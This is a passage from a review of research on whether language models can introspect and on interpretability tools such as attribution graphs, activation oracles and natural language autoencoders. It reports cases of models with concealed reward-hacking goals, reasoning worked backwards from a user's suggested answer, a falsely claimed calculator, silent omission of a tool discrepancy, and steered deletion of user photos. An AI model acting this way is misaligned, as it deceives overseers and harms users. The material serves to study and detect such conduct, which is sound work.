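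The form of the question may also have contributed. Ferrara's models had to return only a structured data object. When Macar and colleagues required a rigid answer format, Gemma3-27B detected fewer injections, although the much larger Qwen3-235B wasn't affected in the same way. In *Latent Introspection*, Pearson-Vogel, Vanek and colleagues (2026) found that a 32-billion-parameter Qwen model usually denied an injection even though its middle layers carried a signal in favour of reporting one, which the last layers weakened. Adding accurate information about introspection to the prompt raised detection from 0.3% to 39.9%.

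Some injected states influence what a model does without appearing in its reports. In *All Quiet on the Neural Front* (2026), injecting a vector for pain led Qwen2.5-32B to delete a user's photographs in at least 80% of trials, even though it could have chosen something harmless. With a vector for sadness, it did so in 16% to 29%. None of its reports after these choices mentioned pain, although a probe could easily detect the pain vector at the point where the model formed its report.

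### Neurofeedback

In neurofeedback, people learn to change their brain activity by watching a measurement of it. Ji-An and colleagues adapted this method for language models in 2025. They showed a model a series of sentences, each labeled 0 or 1 based on the model's activations on that sentence, and asked it to predict the label of a new sentence. Some labels came from a probe trained to separate moral from immoral acts. The models did well, and Ji-An and colleagues concluded that the models could monitor their own activations.

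But a model could also succeed from the text alone, because the sentences with one label describe bad behaviour. To rule this out, Singh and colleagues shuffled the moral labels before training the probe. The new labels still depended on the model's activations, but they no longer matched anything obvious in the text. Accuracy dropped almost to the level a model would reach by always choosing the more common label. A model with some access to its activations might still fail this test, because it has to find an arbitrary direction among thousands from a list of examples.

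Their other control is more conclusive. In a second version of the task, the labels depended on the direction along which the activations varied most. Singh and colleagues trained a simple classifier on the vectors from the lookup table, averaged over each sentence, before any block had processed them. It predicted the labels at least as well as the models did, so the task doesn't require privileged access. They ran the same kind of check on an experiment by Steinmetz Yalon and colleagues, in which models had to predict how strongly they would hold on to a fact such as Paris being the capital of France when the prompt claimed it was Rome. A classifier given only the names again matched or beat the models.

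Ji-An and colleagues also reported that models could control their activations, for example by writing a sentence to match a label. If the label stands for moral behaviour, the model only has to write something kind to match it. Lindsey had Claude write a given sentence while "thinking about" aquariums, which moved its activations towards the aquarium vector. Telling it not to think about aquariums had a similar but weaker effect. This doesn't require privileged access either, because anyone who read the prompt could have predicted the topic.

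Aoki and colleagues removed these clues in *In-Context Neurofeedback*. The model had to repeat one fixed sentence 50 times and received a score from 0 to 100 after each repetition. The score came from a probe on the model's activations, such as one that measures how positive a sentence is, and the only instruction was to maximise the score. More positive activations raised the score in one condition and lowered it in another. A model that could control its activations should have moved them in opposite directions in the two conditions.

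In the clearest example, the activations became more positive in both conditions and also when the scores were random. Across four models, three kinds of probe, five depths and two measures, 45 of the 120 comparisons showed a statistically significant difference in the right direction. All the effects were small, and 19 of the 45 came from one model, Qwen3-8B. A later study, *Cross-Model In-Context Neurofeedback Reveals (Limited) Activation Control in LLMs* (2026), also found only limited control.

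Many internal signals are correlated with something else a model can use. If a certain activation is always high in sentences about crime, a model can report it correctly by checking whether the sentence is about crime. Researchers can break this correlation by changing the activation while leaving the sentence as it is. According to Rubin and colleagues, Tang and colleagues (2026) found that accurate reports can rely on correlated signals and that training on such interventions makes models rely on them less.

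### From disturbances to ordinary computation

Interventions have a large advantage over other tests because the researchers know what they changed and the text stays the same. When Opus 4.1 answers no on 100 control trials and yes on a fair number of injection trials, the difference must come from its activations. This is good evidence that information about a model's activations can affect its reports before it has written anything that reveals the change.

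Noticing an injected vector is much weaker evidence that a model can explain its ordinary computation. Gemma's circuit responds to departures from normal activity, but people mostly want to ask about normal activity. If a model tends to agree with whatever the user suggests, its activations while doing so are presumably typical for it, so an anomaly detector would not respond. Ordinary computation also doesn't involve a large vector added from outside. A model could therefore detect injections reliably without being able to explain how it adds two numbers.

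Conversely, a model might have a useful ability that injection tests miss because it only appears in situations that arose during training. One of Lindsey's experiments comes closer to such a situation. He inserted the word "bread" as the model's answer where it made no sense, then asked whether the model had meant to say it. Opus 4.1 usually called it an accident. But when he also injected the "bread" vector into the activations from before that answer, the model tended to say the word was intentional and give a reason for choosing it. Its judgment about whether it had meant to say the word seems to have depended on a trace of what it had been about to say.

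This check worked best with injections in an earlier layer than the one where Opus 4.1 was best at noticing injected thoughts, so the two abilities probably rely on different mechanisms. Lindsey suspects that models may have several narrow abilities instead of a general one. If he is right, success at detecting injections is weak evidence that a model can explain its arithmetic or its reasons for a choice. To test that, researchers would have to measure the ordinary computation and compare the model's explanation with it.

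## Comparing a model's explanation with the measured computation

Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025), in *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, asked Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Haiku for 36 + 59, and it answered 95. When they asked how it got that, it said it had added the ones to make 15, carried the 1 and then added the tens. Schools teach this method, but the researchers traced the model's computation and found that it had used a different one.

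To trace a computation, researchers first split the activations into features, then work out which features influence which, and finally change some features to see whether the output changes as predicted.

### Splitting activations into features

Because of superposition, researchers often train a second network to separate a model's features. The best-known kind is the sparse autoencoder, which turns a vector of activations into a much longer list of numbers, one per feature, and then uses the list to approximate the original vector. Its training error increases with the difference between the original vector and the approximation, and also when more features are active, so the autoencoder learns to describe each vector with only a few features. In the earlier example with two activations and three features, a perfect autoencoder would turn (−0.5, 0.87) into 0 for French, 1 for football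 and 0 for capitals.

The features come without names. Researchers read the passages on which a feature is active and choose a label that seems to fit.

A sparse autoencoder describes the activations at one place in the network, but not how the network computes the next ones. A transcoder imitates a feedforward layer instead: it reads what goes into the layer and predicts what comes out, again using only a few features at a time. Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues (2025), in *Circuit Tracing*, developed a cross-layer version, in which a feature reads the residual stream at one layer and can contribute to the output of that feedforward layer and all later ones. The predicted output of the third layer, for example, is

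ŷ₃ = D₁₃a₁ + D₂₃a₂ + D₃₃a₃,

where a₁, a₂ and a₃ list how active each layer's features are, and the D's are matrices learned in training. For Claude 3.5 Haiku, the researchers used a transcoder with 30 million features.

### Attribution graphs

Replacing the feedforward layers with the transcoder produces a replacement model made of features that people can label, but it only roughly copies the original. In tests on a small 18-layer model, the best replacement predicted the same most likely next token as the original only 50% of the time, though Ameisen and colleagues left out the easiest tokens.

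The researchers therefore correct the replacement model separately for each prompt. They add back the transcoder's error at each layer as an "error node" and copy the attention patterns (how much each token draws on each earlier one) from the original model's run. The corrected replacement gives exactly the same output as the original. But nobody can interpret the error nodes, and copying the attention patterns doesn't explain why the model moved information from one token to another.

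With those parts fixed, the input to each feature is a sum of contributions. If an earlier feature has an activation of 2 and its link to the later feature has a weight of 0.5, it contributes 1. An attribution graph shows each contribution as an arrow. Since even a short prompt can produce millions of arrows, a program removes the parts that hardly affect the output. This typically leaves a tenth of the nodes and about 80% of the behaviour that the full graph explained. The researchers then group similar features by hand.

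Claude 3.5 Haiku completes "Fact: the capital of the state containing Dallas is" with "Austin". In the graph, features for Dallas activate features for Texas, which combine with features for capitals to produce "Austin". The graph also has a direct path from Dallas to Austin. To check whether the Texas step was real, Lindsey and colleagues suppressed the Texas features in the original model and activated California features they had found with a prompt about Oakland. The model then answered "Sacramento".

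### How the model adds 36 and 59

For the sum, the graph has two main parallel paths. One estimates the size of the answer. A feature for adding something near 57 feeds into a feature for adding something near 36 to something near 60, which feeds into a feature for sums near 92. The other path finds the last digit. A feature for adding a number that ends in 9 feeds into a feature for adding a number ending in 6 to one ending in 9, which feeds into a feature for sums ending in 5. Together, the two paths give 95, the closest number to 92 that ends in 5.

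The feature that combines 6 and 9 works like an entry in a memorised addition table, and the model also uses it where the text contains no sum, such as in a citation of volume 36 of the journal *Polymer*. The journal began in 1960, so the year of volume 36 is 1959 + 36 = 1995, and the feature is active when the model predicts that year. When Lindsey and colleagues replaced it with the feature for two numbers ending in 9, the prediction changed to 1998. The new year ends in 8, as 9 + 9 does, which is good evidence that the feature's label is right.

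The model's explanation is partly correct, because the model does handle the 6 and the 9 separately to get a 5. But the graph contains no carried 1, and it has an estimate of the whole sum instead of a step that adds the tens digits. The explanation omits this estimate. The researchers also traced the answer in the conversation where they asked for the explanation and found the same features, so the model hadn't switched to carrying there.

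### Why it described carrying

The model learned to add and to explain addition from different examples. Training on a text that contains "36 + 59 = 95" makes 95 more probable, through whatever computation reduces the error. Training on someone's explanation of a sum makes that person's words more probable, and people write about carrying the 1. The training algorithm never compares the explanation with the features that produced the answer. The model also couldn't have learned the true explanation from text, because nobody had written about its feature for sums near 92.

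A model that actually carried digits would probably give the same explanation, for the same reason. That explanation would be accurate but not grounded in the computation, so a match between the two wouldn't be evidence of introspection.

The wording of the question may partly explain why the model described carrying, which is a sound way to justify 95 but a poor description of what the model did. Someone who asks how you got 95 often wants to check the answer, and carrying is a good way to do that.

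Lindsey likewise notes that human writing contains many demonstrations of introspection, which give models a "playbook" for sounding introspective whether or not they are. In his injection experiments, Opus 4.1 noticed the "all caps" vector and also described the injected thought as overly intense. He could verify that the model had detected an injection and named the concept, but the description of its intensity may have been an embellishment.

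The psychologists Richard Nisbett and Timothy Wilson argued that people also give confident but wrong accounts of their own reasons. In its summary of the 2025 research, Anthropic makes the more modest point that even neuroscientists don't know all the details of how their own brains work. These comparisons don't explain the model's mistake, but they make it less surprising that a system can add without being able to describe accurately how it does so.

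### Written reasoning and hidden motives

Models often write out their reasoning before they answer, but this text may not accurately describe the computation. Lindsey and colleagues compared the written reasoning with the computation in three cases. In one, Claude 3.5 Haiku had to find the square root of 0.64. It wrote that it was using the square root of 64, and the attribution graph showed that it was. Suggesting a different final answer in the prompt didn't change the result.

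The other cases involved the cosine of 23,423, which the model can't calculate, at least not directly. In one, it claimed to have used a calculator, but it didn't have one. From the graph, it appeared to have guessed, although the researchers can't rule out a calculation that their tools missed.

In the third case, the user said they had worked out the final answer by hand and got 4. The last step of the problem was to multiply the cosine by 5. The graph showed the model working backwards, dividing 4 by 5 to get 0.8 and then presenting 0.8 as the cosine. Suppressing the features for 4, for 5 or for dividing by 5 moved the model away from 0.8. When the researchers suggested other final answers, the written reasoning consistently ended at those answers.

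Lindsey and colleagues also studied a model that Marks and colleagues had trained to pursue a hidden goal. The goal was to exploit the biases of reward models, which are programs that score a language model's answers during training. According to documents in its training data, for example, reward models prefer poems that end with a verse about the poem itself. Training also penalised the model for mentioning these biases, so it did not disclose them when asked.

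A feature for the biases was active in all 100 short conversations the researchers tried, whatever the topic, but in only 1 of the same 100 texts without the conversation format. Suppressing this feature and related ones reduced the probability of starting a verse about the poem from about 48% to 12%. For another bias, a fondness for adding chocolate to recipes, most of the effect came through paths that didn't involve these features.

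This model is silent because training discouraged an answer, whereas the mistake about carrying occurred because training never taught the right one. Comparing an explanation with the measured computation can show that the explanation is false or incomplete, but finding out why also requires knowledge of the training.

### Rating its own mood

Martorell and Bianchi (2026), in *Quantitative Introspection in Language Models*, tested whether a model's ratings of its own state match its activations. They studied wellbeing, interest, focus and impulsivity in eight models with 1 to 27 billion parameters, using 100 ten-turn conversations per model in which Gemini 2.5 Flash played the user. They asked the tested model to rate one state at a time from 0 to 9, and compared each rating with the output of a linear probe trained on contrasting responses, such as happy and sad ones. They use words like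 "wellbeing" only for the directions in the activations that the probes measure, and take no position on whether models feel anything.

Small models tend to repeat the same few numbers, so an early version of the study used the average of the possible ratings, weighted by their probabilities. If a model gives 7 a probability of 0.6 and 8 a probability of 0.4, its rating is 7.4. This makes small changes visible even when the model would always answer 7.

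Adding a probe's vector to the activations changed the ratings in the expected direction, so the ratings depend causally on something inside the model, as Comșa and Shanahan's definition of introspection requires. In that early version, which used 40 conversations for each of five models, Martorell and Bianchi recommended ratings as a practical way to track a model's states. In their latest version, they advise against using a rating this way unless someone has shown that it tracks the state the model was in before the question was asked.

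Asking a model about its state changes that state. The model's ratings explained 13.6% of the variance in the probe scores after the question but only 2.0% before it, and people want to know about the state before the question. Even the higher figure may overstate how well the models report their states, because the later probe uses activations from the same forward pass that produces the rating and may partly detect the rating itself. Martorell and Bianchi compare this to research on people, in which psychologists have long known that observing something can alter it.

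The ratings also weren't specific to the state being rated. A rating matched its own state's probe better than the other three probes in only 9 of the 32 combinations of model and state, and picking a probe at random would give about 8. A model's ratings of different states also tended to rise and fall together (average correlation 0.23), although the probe scores from before the question did not (−0.10). Similarity between the probes explained little of this pattern.

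The researchers also asked each model to rate the user and, in the third person, "the assistant". The model's rating of itself had standardised associations of 0.31 to 0.44 with its rating of the assistant and 0.27 to 0.38 with its rating of the user. If a model reports a similar mood for itself and the user, it may be rating the conversation rather than itself.

Larger models distinguished themselves from the user somewhat better and gave less similar ratings to different states, but their ratings didn't follow the matching probe any more closely. Martorell and Bianchi used compressed versions of all the models and only one wording per state, so another format might work better. The probes may also measure the emotion expressed in a response more than any separate internal state. But they point out that a rating that doesn't follow the mood of the model's last response is a poor measure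 even of that mood.

### What a model can put into words

Some of a model's activations may be much easier for it to report than others. *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* (2026) introduces a tool for finding the easier ones, the Jacobian lens. For each layer, the lens estimates how a small change in the activations would affect the last layer's activations at the current token and all later ones, averaged over a thousand prompts. The resulting matrix converts that layer's activations into the last layer's format, and the model's usual final step turns them into scores for words. The highest-scoring words are those that the activations generally make the model more likely to say, now or later.

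The researchers asked Claude Sonnet 4.5 to count to five and "introspect deeply". It just counted, but the lens found words including "halfway" and "done", which appeared in neither the prompt nor the output. The representations the lens detects are a small part of the model's activity. When the researchers suppressed them, the model could still write fluently but struggled with more complex reasoning. Hugging Face's *J-Space* describes a related experiment in which an intervention prevented the model from explicitly reporting that something was Spanish, although it continued to use that fact automatically.

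This may explain the mistake about carrying. If the features for sums near 92 and sums ending in 5 are outside the reportable part, no wording of the question would get the model to describe them. Researchers could test this guess by looking for those features with the lens.

Anthropic's *A global workspace in language models* (2026) compares this division to the one in people, who can describe a plan to go shopping but not how their brain adjusts their posture. The reportable part in models resembles the one in people more in what it does than in how it works. In the brain, it depends on signals that travel in loops, while in language models the researchers found it within a single forward pass.

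### The measured computation is an interpretation too

All these comparisons treat the researchers' account as the correct one. But the researchers studied a replacement model, and Ameisen and colleagues point out that even if its output exactly matches the original's, it may not compute that output the same way. The researchers also had to choose the labels and decide which features belong together.

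Interventions on the original model help test the graph, but some provide less independent evidence than they appear to. The method holds activations at their altered values up to a chosen layer, so any effects on features before that layer automatically agree with the graph. Lindsey and colleagues therefore give the most weight to changes in the model's output, such as the switch from Austin to Sacramento.

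The tools also miss much of the computation. Lindsey and colleagues got satisfying insight from about a quarter of the prompts they tried, and they published the successes. Even in those, they think they found only a small fraction of the mechanisms. Bushnaq (2024) estimated in *Lucius Bushnaq's Shortform* that inserting a single sparse autoencoder of the time into a language model usually made its predictions as bad as those of a model trained with less than a tenth, or even a hundredth, of the computation. That is a lot of information to lose for a tool meant to describe the activations, though newer autoencoders may do better.

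The comparisons therefore aren't equally convincing. The claim about the calculator is false whatever the graph shows. The evidence that the model reasoned backwards is strong, because changing the suggested answer changed the reasoning. The evidence against carrying is weaker, since a carrying mechanism could be hidden in the error nodes or the attention patterns. Even if one is, the model's explanation would still omit the estimate of the whole sum.

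By late 2026, the two best-known interpretability teams were no longer mainly trying to explain a network completely. Google DeepMind's team announced this change in *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* (2025). In *Interpretability team priorities update*, Lindsey (2026) reports a similar shift at Anthropic, where the team now focuses on catching misbehaviour that models don't mention and finding its causes. One reason is that Claude Mythos 5.2 can solve much more without writing out its reasoning than earlier Claude models could, so the written reasoning is less useful as a check.

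Work on the tools continues. In June, Anthropic's *Circuits Updates* (2026) called sparse autoencoders a valuable tool. In the October *Circuits Updates*, Ayonrinde and Lindsey (2026) presented an improved Jacobian lens, which averages different groups of activations separately and mostly discards the groups that give poor results.

Others doubt that researchers need a second network. In *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*, Cammarata treats a hidden unit's positive and negative activations as separate "neuron poles" and estimates that about 90% of the poles in Qwen3-32B have one main job. He describes the figure as preliminary, and it depends on how weak an activation must be to be ignored and on what counts as one job. If he is right, researchers could trace a sum through the model's own hidden units without worrying that a replacement model works differently, though they would still have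 to decide what each unit's job is.

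## Training a model to describe its own activations

Researchers usually name a feature by reading the passages on which it is active. They could instead give the model its activations as input and ask it to describe them. This is easy in a transformer because the vectors in its residual stream have the same length as its token embeddings. A researcher can record a residual stream vector while the model reads one text, then insert it into a second prompt in place of a word's embedding.

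In *Learning Self-Interpretation from Interpretability Artifacts*, Pepper, McKenzie and colleagues (2026) use a second prompt that asks what a placeholder means. They replace the placeholder with the recorded vector and write the first few words of the model's reply, so the model only has to complete a definition. If the first text asked about "propagating gradients back through a neural network", a good completion would be "backpropagation in neural networks".

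This task is easier than the one in Lindsey's injection experiments because the prompt identifies where the vector is, whereas Lindsey's model had to notice a vector without that help. The vector also comes from an earlier run, so the model is reading a record of its activations, as the man with the fever read a thermometer.

### Reading activations without training

The method goes back to two papers from 2024. SelfIE, by Haozhe Chen and colleagues, had language models describe their own activations in this way. Patchscopes, by Ghandeharioun and colleagues, is a more general framework in which a researcher can take an activation from any layer and token, transform it with some function, and insert it at any layer and token of another prompt. Several older interpretability methods are special cases of this framework.

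Without training, the results depend heavily on the length of the inserted vector. According to Pepper and colleagues, Kharlapenko and colleagues found that most vectors work only within a narrow range of lengths that varies by vector. Outside that range, the model still writes a confident definition. Pepper and colleagues give the example of a feature that is active where code specifies what happens after an event, such as a mouse click. At one length, a Llama model defined it as "a small hill or mound of earth". At twice that length, the model described a device that detects and reports events, which is close. At three times the length, it described a formal meeting. Someone who didn't already know the answer would have no reason to prefer the second definition.

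LatentQA, by Pan and colleagues (also 2024), added training by fine-tuning a model to answer questions about inserted activations. The activations came from conversations whose instructions the researchers had written, so they knew the correct answers. For example, if an instruction told the assistant to talk like a pirate, they could insert activations from that conversation and ask about the assistant's tone.

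### A frozen model and 4,097 new numbers

Fine-tuning changes the model, so it may no longer be quite the model whose activations the researchers wanted to understand. Pepper and colleagues therefore leave all its weights alone and only change the vector before inserting it. One of their smallest adapters (not a LoRA adapter, which would change the model's computation) turns the recorded vector h into

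f(h) = αh + b,

where α is a single number and b is a vector as long as h. If h is (1, 0), α is 2 and b is (0.5, 3), the model receives (2.5, 3). Llama-3.1-8B has 4,096 numbers in its residual stream, so its adapter has 4,097.

The researchers trained the adapter on features from sparse autoencoders, each paired with a label that a language model had written after reading passages where the feature was active. They inserted each feature's vector and adjusted α and b to make the model more likely to answer with the label.

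They then had the model describe features it hadn't been trained on. To test a description, they asked the model to write very short conversations that fitted it, and checked whether the feature was active in them. On Llama-3.3-70B, 66.8% of the conversations based on the adapter's descriptions activated the feature, compared with 48.1% without the adapter and 50.0% for labels of the kind used in training. The adapter got six attempts per feature, and they chose the best one using a separate run of the test. Adding five paraphrases of each label raised the labels' score to 60.4%, so most of the adapter's lead over them came from having more attempts.

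The descriptions can be better than the labels used to train the adapter. Many of those labels are vague or wrong, but the adapter has only 4,097 parameters, too few to memorise tens of thousands of labels, so it can only capture what they have in common. In the same way, a line fitted to noisy measurements can be closer to the truth than most of the measurements.

About 85% of the reduction in training error came from b, which is the same for every feature. Given a vector of zeros instead of a feature, the model wrote a generic description in the style of the training labels. Training on labels in capitals produced descriptions in capitals that were still accurate. So b mainly determines what kind of answer the model gives. Everything specific to a feature must come from αh, which is just the original vector made longer or shorter. This is good evidence that the frozen model could already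 interpret many of its own vectors and that training mostly supplied the format.

Other tasks needed larger adapters. In one, the model received vectors for Wikipedia topics, made the same way as Lindsey's, and wrote six descriptions of each. The best of the six matched the right topic among almost 50,000 in 94% of cases, compared with 1% without training. That result used an adapter with 16.8 million numbers, while the small one reached 79%.

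Pepper and colleagues also looked for intermediate reasoning steps missing from a model's output. Llama correctly completes "The author of the novel The Republic was born in the city of" with "Athens" and never mentions Plato. The trained method's descriptions named the missing person or thing at least once for 91.0% of 500 such questions, compared with 56.4% for the untrained method. However, the researchers generated 6,400 descriptions per question, covering every layer and 20 token positions. On questions where both methods succeeded, only about 4% of the trained method's descriptions named the missing person or thing. A reader who didn't already suspect Plato would therefore have to pick him out from thousands of descriptions.

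### Activation Oracles

A definition is little help in finding out something specific, such as whether the model represents a statement as true. Karvonen, Chua and colleagues (2025) scaled up LatentQA in *Activation Oracles*, training models to answer any question about activations. An oracle is a copy of the model under study with a LoRA adapter. Its prompt contains the number of the layer the activations came from, a question mark as a placeholder for each activation, and a question such as "Is this a positive sentiment?"

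The researchers scale each recorded vector to the length of the oracle's own activation vector after the second block, then add the two. For example, if the oracle's vector is (3, 4), its length is 5, so a recorded vector of (0, 10) shrinks to (0, 5) and the sum is (3, 9). Scaling this way avoids having to search for the right length each time.

Each oracle trained on about a million examples of three kinds. Some were Pan and colleagues' questions about hidden instructions. Others were yes-or-no questions about a text, such as whether a statement was true. In the largest group, the oracle received the activations for up to 20 consecutive tokens and had to predict the tokens just before or after them. These examples need no labels, so any text can supply them, and adding them improved results on most tests.

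The main tests used models that other researchers had trained to keep secrets. In one, 20 versions of Google's Gemma 2 each gave hints about a secret word, such as "moon", without using it. Karvonen and colleagues recorded activations while a model declined to reveal its word, then asked the oracle for the word. The oracle was right 21% of the time, compared with 4% for the best previous method that used the model's internals. On another test, where a Llama model followed secret instructions in an encoded form, the figures were 59% and 52%. On one of the three secret-keeping tests, the best method that didn't use the model's internals did better than the oracle. It had the model continue a user's message beginning with words like "The secret is".

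Oracles can answer questions correctly without detecting anything about the model's internal state beyond the text it has just read. Activations contain a lot of information about that text, so an oracle could reconstruct it and infer the answer. *Building Better Activation Oracles* (2026) notes that this makes oracles hard to evaluate.

One way around the problem is to ask about something that isn't in the text. Karvonen and colleagues adapted such a test from *Do Activation Verbalization Methods Convey Privileged Information?* (2025). They fine-tuned models on biographies of 100 invented people, recorded the models' activations on a text as short as "My name is Maria Silva", and asked the oracle for her favourite food. The oracle was a copy of the original model and hadn't been trained on the biographies, so it could only get the answer from the activations or by guessing.

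The oracles for open models were right about 14% of the time, up from about 5% without training, and the one for Claude 3.5 Haiku reached 35%. These scores are low, but the activations may not contain much more relevant information, since linear probes trained for the task got only 25% on a similar dataset. In the earlier test, models trained with LatentQA had not done statistically significantly better than chance.

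### Rebuilding the activation from its description

Both kinds of training need examples where the researchers know what the activations represent, or at least which text they came from. *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni et al., 2026) introduces the natural language autoencoder, which needs no correct descriptions for its main training. It consists of two copies of the model. The first, the verbalizer, receives an activation vector h and writes an explanation of it. The second, the reconstructor, receives only the explanation and produces an estimate ĥ of the original vector. The error is the squared distance ‖h − ĥ‖².

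The score is 1 minus the ratio of the reconstructor's average error to the error from always guessing the average activation. If always guessing the average gives an error of 0.8 and the reconstructor's error is 0.2, the score is 0.75. Training adjusts the reconstructor to reduce its error and makes the verbalizer more likely to write explanations that lead to accurate reconstructions.

An explanation can score well without being true or even readable, because the two copies could develop a private code. In some early runs, the text turned into gibberish while the score kept rising. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues now begin by training both copies on summaries that Claude Opus 4.5 wrote of the text the model had been reading. This alone gives a score of 0.3 to 0.4, and the main training raises it to between 0.6 and 0.8. The researchers checked the finished explanations for a hidden code by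 paraphrasing them, shuffling their points and translating them into French. The score fell only slightly, so most of the information seems to be in the ordinary meaning of the words.

In one example, Claude Opus 4.6 had to solve an arithmetic problem whose answer was 491, using a tool that the researchers had rigged to return 492. The model reported 491 without mentioning the discrepancy. The explanations of its activations suggested that it had worked out 491 before using the tool. An attribution graph supported this by showing that features for numbers ending in 91 were already active while the model read the question.

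The researchers also edited an explanation to test whether it was related to the model's behaviour. Opus 4.6 was writing the second line of a couplet after "He saw a carrot and had to grab it", and the explanation of its activations at the end of the first line mentioned a rabbit. The researchers changed "rabbit" to "mouse" and made similar changes elsewhere in the explanation. They then ran both versions through the reconstructor and added the difference between the two resulting vectors to the model's activations. About half the time, the model then rhymed with "mouse" or "house".

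The hardest test used the model that Marks and colleagues had trained to pursue a hidden goal, exploiting the biases of reward models. According to Anthropic's *Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026), an AI investigator with access to these explanations, but not to the training data, discovered the goal in 12% to 15% of attempts. With other tools, it succeeded less than 3% of the time. Results also depended on the layer. Explanations of activations from a later layer included individual biases but never the idea of reward models, which connects them.

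### Does a model explain itself better than another model can?

All these methods give the activations to a copy of the model that produced them. *Training Language Models to Explain Their Own Computations* (Li, Guo and colleagues, 2025) tested whether using a copy matters by training different models to explain the same target model on three tasks.

The first task was to describe features, as in Pepper and colleagues' work. In the second, the researchers took a prompt such as "Paris is the capital of", replaced some of the target's activations with those from "Rome is the capital of", and asked the explainer whether and how the target's answer would change. The question included the inserted activations. In the third, which involved no activations, the target answered multiple-choice questions that came with a hint, such as "Hint: B", and the explainer had to predict what the target would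 answer if the hint were removed.

| Task | Target model explains itself | Another model explains it | Target model without training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Describing features | 76.2 | 70.3 | 40.1 |
| Predicting the effect of changed activations | 64.0 | 54.1 | 5.0 |
| Predicting the effect of removing a hint | 83.4 | 58.1 | 8.9 |

In the feature task, the target was Llama-3.1-8B and the other model was Qwen3-8B. The score is a language model's rating of how closely the descriptions match the reference labels. In the other two tasks, the models swapped roles, and the score is the percentage of completely correct answers.

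Self-explanation also needed less data. With 0.8% of the training examples, Llama reached 71% of its final score for describing its own features. Qwen, describing the same features, reached 35% of its final score, which was lower than Llama's.

In these experiments, the target stays fixed while a copy learns to explain it, so strictly speaking the target doesn't explain itself. Training changes the copy, and the copy's explanations can come to fit the copy better than they fit the target. Guo and colleagues found this effect, called introspective coupling, which depends on a penalty for changes in behaviour.

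The penalty can be very weak. Training minimises the error on the explanations plus λ times a measure of how far the behaviour has drifted, and the effect appeared once λ reached about 0.005. The effect also persisted when Guo and colleagues trained the model on other data that changed its behaviour, so developers might not have to write new explanations whenever they update a model. The researchers think the effect depends on the training explanations staying roughly true of the model throughout, but one of their experiments, which varied the speed of training, didn't fit this account. They don't claim that the model has metacognition.

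### The shared-coordinates objection

Singh and colleagues think models are better at explaining their own activations for a much simpler reason. A model's later layers already work with the directions it uses to represent features. In the toy example of superposition, a network used the direction (1, 0) for French and (−0.5, 0.87) for football. Another network could represent the same features just as well with all the directions rotated, so that (1, 0) stood for football. That second network would treat the first network's vector for French as football. Singh and colleagues conclude that the advantage follows from the architecture and isn't evidence of introspection in the psychological sense.

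Li and colleagues make this argument in one paragraph and don't test it, but their results support it. Llama-3.1-70B is much more capable than the 8B target, yet it scored only 63.9 when it had to learn to translate the target's vectors from scratch. When the researchers first trained the translation separately, by matching the two models' activations on ordinary text, it scored 74.1. On complete activations rather than single features, the same step nearly tripled its score.

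Two close relatives of the target did at least as well on the target's features as the target itself. Llama-3-8B, its predecessor, scored 77.0, and a version of the target trained to follow instructions scored 77.1. The target therefore fails Song and colleagues' test for introspection on this task, because a related model did just as well with the same amount of computation.

Li accepts that a model shares its own coordinates and counts this as part of the advantage, since an outside model needs data to learn the translation and to approximate mechanisms that the target already has. If the aim is to get good explanations with little training data, she is right, and the results support her. But Singh and colleagues were asking whether the model represents its own states as states of itself, and needing less training data doesn't answer that question.

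The hint task results answer this objection better. The task involves no inserted vector, so both explainers read the same words and neither has anything to translate. Yet the gap between them was 25 points, the largest of the three, which shared coordinates for inserted vectors can't explain. The model probably reuses the computation that produces its behaviour, which an outside model can only imitate. Guo and colleagues' activation swaps support this explanation.

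This reply shows that the advantage isn't always due to translation, but it doesn't establish introspection in Singh and colleagues' sense. A model could predict what it would answer without the hint by working out that answer, which requires no representation of its own processing. The advantage also may not extend far beyond such questions, since Karvonen and colleagues found none when the task involved real conversations.

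### Invented explanations

All these methods sometimes produce made-up explanations. Karvonen and colleagues report that their oracles often guess because they aren't trained to express uncertainty. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues trained their own oracles. When they asked one why a model had answered a question about bypassing electronic locks as it did, it made up a story about memorable brand names. Rewording a question could also change these oracles' scores by about 10 points.

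A question makes guessing easier because it suggests plausible answers. If a researcher asks an oracle whether the model thinks the user is Russian, a yes might reflect the activations or just the question. The verbalizer in a natural language autoencoder isn't asked a question, so a mention of "Russian" in its explanations is more informative. When an early version of Opus 4.6 answered English messages in Russian, the explanations mentioned Russian well before the reply. Researchers then found training examples in which someone had translated the prompt into English but not the response.

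The verbalizer's explanations also contain invented details. Its explanations of the rabbit couplet included a quotation about a white jacket that appeared nowhere in the text. Such errors are easy to catch by checking the explanation against the text. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues made such checks systematically and found that general claims, such as that a text is about Korean history, were more reliable than specific ones, such as the title of a source. Claims that recurred in the explanations of several neighbouring tokens were also more often true.

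Another check is to delete a claim from the explanation and run the reconstructor again. If the claim describes something in the activation, the reconstruction should get worse. On average, deleting true claims did more damage than deleting false ones, but the difference was too noisy to tell whether a particular claim was true. The proportion of false claims also stayed about the same during training while the reconstructions improved, so a higher reconstruction score doesn't mean that individual claims are more reliable.

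Claims about what the model is thinking are harder to check, since there is no text to compare them with. On a standard set of programming problems, the explanations indicated in 26% of cases that Opus 4.6 knew it was being tested, compared with less than 1% in ordinary use. To test this measure, the researchers changed things that ought to affect the model's suspicions, for example by making the test questions more realistic, and the measure generally moved in the expected direction. This supports the comparison between tests and ordinary use, but it doesn't show that the 26% figure is accurate or that any particular explanation is correct.

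For features, Pepper and colleagues' test is more direct, because a wrong description usually leads to texts that don't activate the feature. The phrase about a mound of earth scored 0% on this test, while the trained adapter's description of code that responds to events scored 100%. The test works because a feature's description can be used to predict which texts will activate it. Most activations represent many things at once, so their descriptions can't be tested this simply.

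### From activations back to weights

The facts about Maria Silva were stored in the fine-tuned model's weights and not in the prompt, so in a sense the oracle recovered information from the weights. But it could do so only after the model read her name and its weights produced activations related to her. Someone who didn't know her name would have no reason to put it in a prompt, so the oracle would never receive those activations. A correct answer also wouldn't show which weights stored the fact.

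None of these methods reads the weights. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues say their method describes what an activation represents at one point but can't show how representations combine across layers or which algorithm the model is using. An explanation might therefore mention 95 without describing the two paths that produced it. Permutation symmetry is another obstacle to reading the weights, because reordering a layer's hidden units doesn't change the residual stream, so the explanation stays the same.

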